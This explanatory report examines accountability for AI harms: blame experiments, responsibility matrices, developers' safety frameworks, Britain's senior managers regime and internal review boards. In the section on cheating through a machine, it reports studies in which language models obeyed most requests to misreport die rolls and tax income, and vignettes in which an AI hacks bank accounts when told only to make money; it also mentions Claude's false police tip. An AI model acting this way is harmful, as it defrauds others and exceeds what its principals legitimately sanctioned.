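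These six cases are not a representative sample. Each became famous for a reason that also affects who answered: a woman died, hundreds of thousands of people received false debts, a customer sued over a plane ticket, or the victim was a programmer with a blog. The false tip is known only because Anthropic looked for it and disclosed it. A developer that never searched its records would have no such incident to report, so a count of published incidents can make the more candid company look worse.

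Cases in which nobody answered for the harm are the most likely to be missing from the record. Unlike a crash victim, a refused loan applicant may never learn that the lender miscoded her parental leave. Famous cases can show that an excuse failed or that a forum lacked a power it needed, but not how often junior staff take the blame or whether people blame an organisation less because it used AI. Experiments on how observers assign blame are a better source for the last question.

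## Does using AI reduce blame, and does accountability make people more careful?

Experiments suggest that using AI can reduce the blame on some of the people involved in a harm, but they don't show that it reliably protects the company. Having to answer for a decision makes people more careful only under certain conditions.

In most studies of blame, volunteers read a short invented story, or vignette, and rate the people, firms and machines in it. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether a person or a program made the decision, and compare the ratings. They cannot do this with a real case, such as Uber's crash in Tempe, because they cannot change what happened.

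### When a person and a machine both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a person and a machine shared the driving of a car and a pedestrian was killed. One drove, while the other monitored and could take over. When only the monitor made a mistake, by taking over a car that was on a safe course and steering it into the pedestrian, participants blamed a machine monitor about as much as a human one.

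In a study with 382 participants, ratings out of 100 combined blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's ratings included blame for the company behind it. When the driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, participants rated the person higher than the machine, whichever was driving. A human driver received about 73 points on average and the machine monitoring him about 49. When the machine drove and the person monitored, the person received 70 and the machine 60. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake alone received 76.

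Participants were not lenient towards machines in general. In another study, with 786 people, a machine driver received 68 points when another machine monitored it and 57 when a person did, although it made the same mistake in both cases. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in stories where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

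The Tempe crash resembled the stories with two failures, since neither Uber's software nor its safety driver braked in time. The experiments suggest that a company may attract less blame if it has a person monitor its system, even if that person adds little safety. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too easy on faulty machines, and that regulation may be needed as well as lawsuits. They collected the ratings when few people had ridden in a self-driving car, so attitudes may have changed since.

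### Discrimination by an algorithm

Studies of discrimination test more directly whether a company benefits from using a machine. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies with stories about a company that hires almost no women because either a personnel specialist or an algorithm rates their applications poorly. In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans rated their outrage, on average, at 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. They thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference.

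The first 240 participants did not produce a significant result, and the team then recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But five further studies found the same pattern. In the largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

Less outrage at the discrimination did not always mean less outrage at the company. Another 458 participants rated their outrage at the company twice. Before they learned of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 points) than at one that did not (11). Afterwards, the scores were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the algorithm gave the company no clear advantage because people had disliked that method from the start. When other participants compared two such companies, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54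 points against 60).

The largest effect on a company was on its perceived legal liability, which a sample of 225 men rated at 67 when a specialist had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. However, the question was about intentional discrimination, and participants had read that such a claim requires prejudice, so an algorithm's apparent lack of prejudice was a fair reason to doubt the claim. Participants did not consider claims against hiring practices that discriminate in effect, which American law also allows regardless of intent. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would excuse a careless lender.

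Learning about the people behind an algorithm can restore the outrage. Participants who read that its programmers worked for a company hostile to women were as outraged as those who read about a human specialist. Those who read that the company treated women well were much less outraged, although the applicants had suffered the same discrimination. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), when an AI system gave a discriminatory explanation for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more, but did not blame the system more.

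Bigman and colleagues also tested 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. The more they claimed to know about AI, the larger the gap between their outrage at a person and at an algorithm. If this holds elsewhere, the staff best able to investigate a complaint about an algorithm may be among the least troubled by it.

### Where the blame goes

How much people blame a user depends heavily on how much he left to the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. If the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. If he had only told it to make money, they rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well.

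Some of this drop in blame is justified, because a user who never asked for a crime is less guilty than one who did. But participants may have been too lenient if the user could have foreseen what the system would do. When a further study added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer reduced how much they saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one.

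*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a similar shift among 300 people who read about a legal decision. As the AI's role grew, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The human also had less authority to intervene when the AI's role was larger, so participants may have been right to assign the human less responsibility.

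The effect of a mere change in wording is harder to justify. According to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, people consider a company less responsible for its AI's mistakes after reading a description of the AI as an agent. This held even for people with experience of AI. A company that writes "our assistant decided" in its apology may benefit in the same way.

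When a court divides up fault, any blame placed on an AI system has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system. After the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person, participants divided the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer. In 27 to 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user.

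The range is wide because there are different ways to calculate the shift. Suppose a juror assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 20 to the user, 50 to the deployer and 20 to the AI. Removing the AI and scaling up the other shares to total 100 per cent raises the victim's share to 12.5 per cent, though the juror thinks no worse of her. Even a small real shift can be expensive. Under contributory negligence, a victim with an injury worth $100,000 recovers nothing if she is 1 per cent at fault, whereas she would lose only $1,000 under a proportional rule.

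Companies generally do not escape blame in this research. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people expect developers to pay more than users for harm done by machines, and that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

### Cheating through a machine

People who expect less blame for what a machine does may also behave worse when they use one. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. They could cheat by reporting higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

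| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without having to ask for one explicitly. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since only one of its seven settings asked for complete accuracy, and someone who chose the middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers.

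In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from language models than from other people. Three of the four models carried out 98 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, and the fourth carried out 79 per cent, whereas most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently, but the participants' use of the dial did not depend on any language model.

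A tax game gave similar results. Participants had to declare their earnings, with 35 per cent going to the Red Cross. The models again obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did. Participants wanted machines to declare about 83 per cent of the income and human agents 85 per cent. The difference is small, but it would matter across a whole tax system.

Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, these experiments suggest that managers have little incentive to give precise instructions. If the head of lending tells an AI agent only to increase profits, she is less likely to have to face what that involves, and other people may blame her less if the agent breaks the law. Her employer can correct this by holding whoever sets the goal accountable for the method too. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine can leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which may make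 this easier.

### When having to answer helps

The dice players did not have to justify their choices to anyone, so the results do not show whether accountability would have made them more honest. Philip Tetlock, who reviewed research on accountability and judgement with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability improves judgement only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose opinions they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

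*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, tested an explanation for these conditions. People who know their audience's opinion take the easy course and move towards it, while people who don't know it have to anticipate objections, so they consider more sides of the question. Those who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it. At the lender, the risk analyst knows that her manager wants the launch, so having to answer to him will probably make her more agreeable. If she instead had to explain her test to outsiders before signing, she would have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

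The effect of accountability also depends on what people must answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare answering for how one reached a decision with answering for how it turned out. People who had to answer for the process searched for more information, estimated probabilities more accurately and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that a demand for good results causes stress without showing people how to achieve them. There were exceptions, such as tasks that called for an overall impression rather than step-by-step analysis, where answering for results worked better.

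Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to organisations. Experimenters usually didn't tell participants what they considered a good process, so participants had to find one they could defend to anybody. A company normally publishes its procedure. If the lender gives its analyst a checklist that omits employment gaps, judging her by the checklist may only teach her to complete it. Experimenters may also have treated participants who answered for the process with more respect, by interviewing them about their reasoning, while some who answered for results simply received a bonus or didn't.

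Departments may respond differently to the same demand to justify themselves. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised the information most acceptable to their own group over the most accurate. In an advertising agency, for instance, researchers tend to favour numbers, while creative staff tend to favour personal judgement. Requiring the lender's data team and lending department to justify themselves could therefore make each more attached to its own way of working.

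### Checking the machine

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's cues instead of checking them, makes this difficult. In *Automation*, Skitka describes a simulated flying task in which half of 80 students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes erred and that their other instruments never did. Of six events the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.4, while students without an aid missed 0.2. When the aid gave six wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted, they followed an average of 3.9. Students with the aid still did better over the whole task, so removing it would not obviously have been an improvement.

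Accountability helped in some of these experiments. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias if they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified enemies in simulated combat. Unless they were held accountable, students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent.

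The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots on airline-style automation, making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This could mean that a sense of responsibility matters more than a formal demand for accountability, or just that careful pilots feel responsible. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that telling people they were responsible for an AI-assisted hiring decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

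Reminding people that they are responsible is much less effective than having a forum that will question them, and neither helps much if they have nothing to check. The lender's loan officers see only a refusal, so telling them that they are responsible for it would worry them more without helping them discover the error over employment gaps.

### From small stakes to companies

The dice task paid at most 60 cents, but Köbis and colleagues cite research in which it predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. One cannot simply apply the percentages to managers, who have much more to gain from cheating than the participants did, but also a job and a reputation to lose. The experiments also left out colleagues, who might encourage a manager to cheat or report her for it.

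Participants in blame experiments learn from the vignette who did what, whereas the public may never hear of the lender's data team. Their ratings are therefore a better guide to how people react after an inquiry has established the facts than to whom they blame beforehand. Participants also rate alone, within minutes and without consequences for themselves, while real jurors hear from lawyers and argue with each other. When a difference recurs across several studies, such as the weaker outrage at algorithms, its direction probably carries over to real cases better than its size.

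### Blame or learning?

People tend to defend decisions they have already made, which supports Bovens's warning that an organisation learns less from its mistakes when its staff do not feel safe. US aviation has tried to solve this problem by letting pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The regulator gives up some punishments to learn about dangers that might otherwise stay hidden until a crash. Anthropic's "blameless" reviews follow similar reasoning. The lender might have learned about the employment coding much earlier if the data team could have admitted to it safely.

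Critics reply that blameless reviews can leave serious fault unpunished. The product manager who released the faulty loan model had read the tester's warning, so his was not an innocent slip. If a blameless review protects him too, the tester learns that warnings have no effect, and the applicants never find out who ignored the warning. Aviation's protection is more limited, because it excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and lets the regulator act on evidence from other sources.

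A company could copy this by refusing to use a person's own report against him while remaining free to use the tester's email. It would still have to decide when carelessness counts as serious. The data team knew it was taking a shortcut but probably not whom it would harm. People in that position will keep quiet if they can't predict how their employer would classify the mistake. Staff who build AI also have less to gain from reporting than pilots, who may be on board the next time something goes wrong.

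Asking the questions before a launch removes some of this conflict, because nobody has yet caused harm or has a past decision to defend. The head of lending could explain her cut-off score to people outside her department, whose opinions she does not know, while she can still change it. That would be closer to the conditions under which accountability improved judgement than an inquiry after thousands of refusals. The applicants would still need the inquiry if she got it wrong.

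## Does naming a responsible person solve the problem?

The head of lending can explain her cut-off score before a launch only if everyone agrees that the score is her decision. Many organisations try to settle this in advance by writing down who does what and naming someone to answer for each risk, so that a forum knows whom to call. Whether this also prevents harm depends on what the named person can find out and what she can stop.

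### Matrices, owners and lines of defence

A responsibility matrix lists, for each task, who does the work, who approves it and answers for it, who advises, and who hears about it. (Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed.) Several people can do the work, but normally only one approves it, because two approvers may each rely on the other. The developer could have drawn up this matrix for its faulty release, the version of the loan model that read a blank employment field as zero years in work:

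| Task | Does it | Approves it | Advises | Hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the software reads blank fields | Engineer | Product manager | Tester | Head of model risk |
| Test the new version | Tester | Head of model risk | Engineer | Product manager |
| Release it | Product manager | Head of model risk | Tester, lawyer | Chief executive, customers |
| Watch refusals after the release | Support team | Product manager | Tester | Head of model risk |
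| Withdraw a faulty version | Engineer | Head of model risk | Product manager | Chief executive, customers |

In the original story, the product manager read the tester's warning and released the version anyway. Here he would need approval from the head of model risk, who would have seen the test results, and a regulator would know to start with her. But the matrix identifies only the actor, not the forum that can question her or the consequences she could face, so on its own it falls well short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

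A forum can at least use a matrix to decide what to ask each person. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combined a matrix with interview questions to check whether people did what their role required. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They reported finding problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves.

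The risk of wrongful refusals continues after individual tasks are finished, for as long as anyone uses the model. Organisations therefore also name risk owners, and usually list them in a risk register with the size of each risk and the plan for dealing with it. At the lender, the head of lending is the natural owner of this risk if she can suspend the system as well as set the cut-off.

Some organisations appoint one senior officer for all their AI. Since 2024, the White House has required US federal agencies to have a chief AI officer, who must both promote AI and manage its risks. One officer can see all of the organisation's AI projects, but she may have to judge projects that she has championed. A chief risk officer is in a better position to object because she has no technology to promote.

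The "three lines of defence" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors popularised in 2013, separates these jobs. The first line is the people who run a risk, such as the head of lending and her staff. The second line, usually the risk and compliance departments, sets limits and challenges the first line's decisions. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are working. A risk analyst whose manager earns a bonus for launching on time belongs to the second line in name only. The British parliamentary commission that examined banking after the financial crisis concluded that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security, because risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

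### When the named person cannot act

Suppose the developer's head of model risk won't approve the release because refusals have doubled. The product manager complains to the chief executive, who signed the contract that set the delivery date, and the chief executive tells everyone to go ahead. The matrix still lists the head of model risk as the approver, although she had no real authority to block the release. The developer could correct this by allowing the chief executive to overrule her only in writing and with reasons, which would make the chief executive the approver of that release.

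The head of model risk may instead have the authority to approve a model but lack the information to judge it. The lender's first model wrongly refused a whole group of reliable borrowers, but this barely changed its overall accuracy, so an approver who saw only that figure could have signed in good faith. The matrix should therefore specify what information she must receive. In this case, she needed separate results for people with employment gaps, and the tester's own report instead of the product manager's summary.

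The responsible person may also get the right report at four o'clock on the day before the release, along with nine others. Her signature would then show little more than that she had received the form. A rule postponing the release when a report is late would give her time to read it, but each delay would cost the developer money, and managers would press her to waive the rule.

### What AI developers have put in writing

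Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these documents for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met in an exemplary way. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher made the first assessment of each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

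Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance was 20 per cent, but a framework combining the best provisions from all 12 companies would have scored 75 per cent. That gap was the largest in any group, perhaps because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to organise risk management, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of AI.

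| What the framework should establish | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Owners for risks | Microsoft 75%; Anthropic and NVIDIA 50% | All 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| A central department for AI risk | NVIDIA 50% | All 25% or less |
| A procedure for deciding on releases | Six companies at 75% | Four at 50% or more; Cohere and xAI 10% |

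Most companies thus describe how they decide on a release but not who owns the risk afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. The distinction matters because an officer who makes a decision cannot also review it independently.

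The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic identified who had the final say. OpenAI's leaders made all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and could do so without their internal safety advisers, although the board could reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. An outsider would know whom to question at either company, but not always when those people were obliged to refuse. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which made it hard to show that anyone had broken a promise.

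These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI's own researchers also developed the standard, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

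The companies also keep revising the documents. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions, while the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The change may have made no difference inside the company, but outsiders no longer know which bodies to ask about. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 version. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and explained why at length.

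### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain has gone further than most countries in requiring companies to name responsible individuals, though only in finance. The parliamentary commission on banking found that senior bankers had claimed ignorance or blamed collective decisions, and warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime then introduced the requirement in 2016, first for banks and later for insurers and most other financial firms.

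The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, runs the Senior Managers and Certification Regime with the Financial Conduct Authority. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that a regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also draws up a map of its management structure. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for, and they remain responsible for how they delegate. The PRA prefers to fit new risks, such as those of algorithmic trading, into existing roles, so a lender would have to decide whose statement covers its AI.

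A failed computer project at TSB Bank shows what this can mean for someone who relies on a supplier. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England announced in 2023 that the PRA had fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports that he had failed to ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance from the supplier. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty for breaking the regime's conduct rules for senior managers.

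Abarca lacked information, but he could have demanded it, which is a good reason to hold him responsible. A head of lending who buys a model without asking how it treats people with employment gaps would be in much the same position. The case also took five years, and the regulators had fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times his fine.

Evidence on the regime's wider effects is mostly favourable, but much of it comes from the people the regime governs. In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA itself advised caution because it was surveying firms it regulates. In a separate survey of bank staff, the share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019, but there was no comparison group and the survey had expanded to cover more staff.

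Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Some said decisions were recorded more clearly and made more conscientiously, while others complained that managers "lawyer up" and avoid risk. Interviewees mostly thought the regime had done little to put people off senior jobs. Their later article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), reports a perception that firms made a great effort at first but that regulators have since turned their attention elsewhere.

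Penalties are rare. Over about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 cases to the PRA in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior roles. Figures that the FCA released under a freedom-of-information request give outcomes for 30 investigations into senior managers that it closed between January 2022 and some point in 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. This could mean that managers behave well because they might be punished, or that they have little to fear. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and Hickman and Brener's interviewees were also divided.

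The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the regime's burden on firms, and sets out plans to let them appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Some of those consulted warned that having too few senior roles could leave gaps in accountability or overload the remaining managers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for staff whose employers must currently confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs. The FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year. Most of the changes concern staff below senior management, so the principle that a named senior manager answers for each part of the business would remain.

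### American officers and European job descriptions

A British regulator has to show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. American law is stricter in a few fields, chiefly food and drugs. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict a manager of a minor crime that he neither committed nor knew about, if he had the authority to prevent or correct it and did not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees over food contaminated by rodents in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning to people he considered dependable, but he knew of similar trouble at another warehouse. He was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives whose company's eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

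The doctrine allows a manager to argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. This makes it fairer than it first appears, since a company cannot pass the punishment to someone who has a title but no authority. It could already apply to AI in a medical device, which the same food and drug law covers, but not to AI companies in general.

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires a company to describe people's duties but does not make anyone personally liable. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must have a written quality management system covering matters such as testing, data and incident reports. This must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and a responsibility matrix could form a large part of that framework. The Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary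 competence, training and authority. The lender's loan officers would not meet that standard because they cannot change a refusal.

The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Getting information to the forum

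A regulator can know whom to question but never learn that anything went wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses this for the largest AI developers. They must publish a safety framework and report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to a manager with power over the matter. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and regularly pass the reports to their directors. A warning like the tester's could then reach the directors without going through the product manager.

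New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It has no whistleblower section of its own, although the state's general labour law protects many employees who report dangers to the public.

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows the limits of such deadlines. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would probably not have counted as critical in either state. If it had, the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police after discovering the tip would have met California's deadline but not New York's. Neither law would have shortened the 72 days the company took to notice the tip, because the deadlines run from discovery. Somebody at the company needs to be responsible for looking for incidents as well as reporting them.

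SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines give companies some reason to follow their frameworks, but may also discourage them from writing precise ones. A violation is much easier to prove when a framework promises that a named officer will approve every release than when it refers to an "appropriate governance function". Legislators could prevent this vagueness by specifying the roles that every framework must define.

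### Will the named officer become a scapegoat?

A company could use a named officer as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It might give a junior manager the title of AI risk owner, ignore her advice and dismiss her after the first scandal. Naming her would then be worse than naming no one, because it would give investigators a reason to stop looking.

Naming someone senior reduces this danger. Uber's safety driver took the blame in Tempe partly because nobody above her had a clearly defined duty that a prosecutor could examine. The rules on reasonable steps and on powerlessness also help, because they make a forum ask what the officer could have done. An officer who may have to answer for a system has reason to demand time, staff and a veto before she accepts the job. She will get little of this if the company can easily find someone less demanding, so a regulator should check what powers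 come with the title.

A person can also answer for a harm without taking all the blame for it. The head of lending could explain the wrongful refusals, arrange compensation and show that the data team had concealed its shortcut from her. This is close to Kiener's idea of answerability without fault. This approach works only if the forum is willing to follow the evidence to other people, including those who appointed her.

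### Can more governance mean less control?

The opposite worry is that a company names too many people. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that regulation can leave an organisation with more formal governance but less control over its AI. In his example of automated lending, technology staff run the system, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, another team oversees the data, and operational managers act on the results. Each new requirement may add a committee or an officer without giving anyone more power to change the model, which an outside supplier may control. Frimpong thinks such an organisation can look well governed but be slow to intervene, or unable to.

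Frimpong offers a theory to be tested, without data, and does not claim that this happens everywhere. Parts of it are plausible, since the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had duties without authority, and the lender already depends on a developer whose updates it may be unable to reverse. The British interviews provide some evidence against it, since managers generally agreed that accountability had improved, though they complained of paperwork and caution.

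Much depends on whether a new role adds an approval or replaces one. If five departments must agree before anyone can suspend the lending model, adding a sixth will probably make things worse. The lender would do better to let the head of lending suspend the model without their approval and require the other departments to advise her within a day. It should also negotiate a right to return to the previous version when the developer's update causes trouble. Without that right, she can only decide on her own to stop using the model.

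## Do internal review boards work?

A head of lending who can suspend a model on her own authority still needs someone to question her before she launches it. Many organisations give this job to a review board, a standing group that examines AI projects or releases and advises on, approves or blocks them. The board is an internal forum, and the project's owner is the actor. If the board's members come from other departments and question the owner early, the board can come close to meeting Tetlock's conditions for accountability that improves judgement.

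### From the first form to the follow-up

At the lender, the head of lending would start a review by stating on a form what the model will decide, whom it will affect and where its data came from. Somebody would then sort projects by risk, a step known as triage. A tool for booking meeting rooms might get five minutes, while a model that refuses loans would get a full review, in which two or three people read the documents and ask for whatever is missing. A reviewer who asked how the data team had coded gaps in employment would have learned of the team's shortcut.

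The board can approve the project, reject it or approve it on conditions. It might require the data team to recode the gaps, and the head of lending to set an alarm for sudden rises in refusals. Each condition needs an owner and a date, and somebody has to check before the launch that the owner has met it. The board should also review the model again when the developer updates it, because the approval covered only the earlier version.

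Other bodies do work that sounds similar:

| Body | What it examines | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review board | AI projects and releases | Staff from several departments | Advise, set conditions or block, as management allows |
| Research ethics committee | Risks to people who take part in a study | Mostly researchers | Stop a study from starting |
| Outside advisory council | Whatever the company brings to it | Experts from elsewhere | Advise, speak publicly, resign |
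| Committee of directors | How executives manage major risks | Members of the company's board | Question executives and, with the right mandate, delay a release |

The substitute people propose most often is the research ethics committee. But Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that, under American rules, such committees are not supposed to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A committee could therefore protect volunteers who try out a lending app, but not the borrowers whom the finished model turns away. It might not review the project at all, since many AI researchers work with existing data and have no human subjects in the official sense.

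### Where a board gets its power

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company must make: the board's duties, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. It was written for companies that build the most capable models, but the choices matter just as much at a lender.

A board's duties may include advising the directors, overseeing releases, helping to assess risks, checking the company's risk management, interpreting its ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases probably gives the board the most influence, because the company can still hold the model back. But if the developer's tester expects the board to catch faults, she may test less thoroughly, and a part-time board will not redo her work.

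A board's legal form determines whether anyone can enforce its decisions. An outside board can sign a contract that binds the company, but if the company breaks it, the worst it faces is a claim for breach. An internal board can get information more easily, but senior managers can disband it, and its members may hesitate to oppose the people who decide on their promotion. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram but not on whether to launch a product.

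Whoever picks and removes a review board's members can shape its opinions without overruling it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore require a special majority and a serious reason to remove a member, and would never allow removal over the substance of a decision. Senior members help a board that can only advise, since executives are more likely to listen to them.

Decision rules can take away a power that the board has on paper. Suppose an eleven-member board can block a release only with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, which means eight. If only eight attend, a single vote against blocking lets the release go ahead. The rule for what happens when the board fails to decide matters even more. A cancelled meeting delays the launch if every model needs the board's approval, but lets the model through if release is automatic unless the board objects. A board that votes on each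 condition separately can also approve a model that none of its members would release, as the developer's three-member board did.

The last choice is how to fund the board and give it access to information. Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid through a trust several years in advance so that the company could not easily use the money as leverage. Axon, an American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. The board had two official meetings a year, which is too few to examine many products. A company can also withhold information from its board or hide it in a long document, so the lender's board would need the right to question the data team directly.

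### What practitioners report

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about boards at work. In 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight had a review board at their organisation, although none of the boards used that name.

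Five of the eight boards could stop a project. Both finance boards decided by consensus. Of the four health boards, one decided by majority vote, one had to be unanimous, one left the decision to its co-chairs and one could only advise. The boards at a technology company and a government body could also only advise. The technology company's board is only one case, but it fits the pattern in other research on AI companies, where ethics staff often have duties but little authority.

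Review times varied widely. At one finance firm, the board approved low-risk models almost instantly and took two weeks to a month to review complex ones. At one health organisation, reviewing a tool that worked with electronic patient records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get people with other jobs to finish the work on time.

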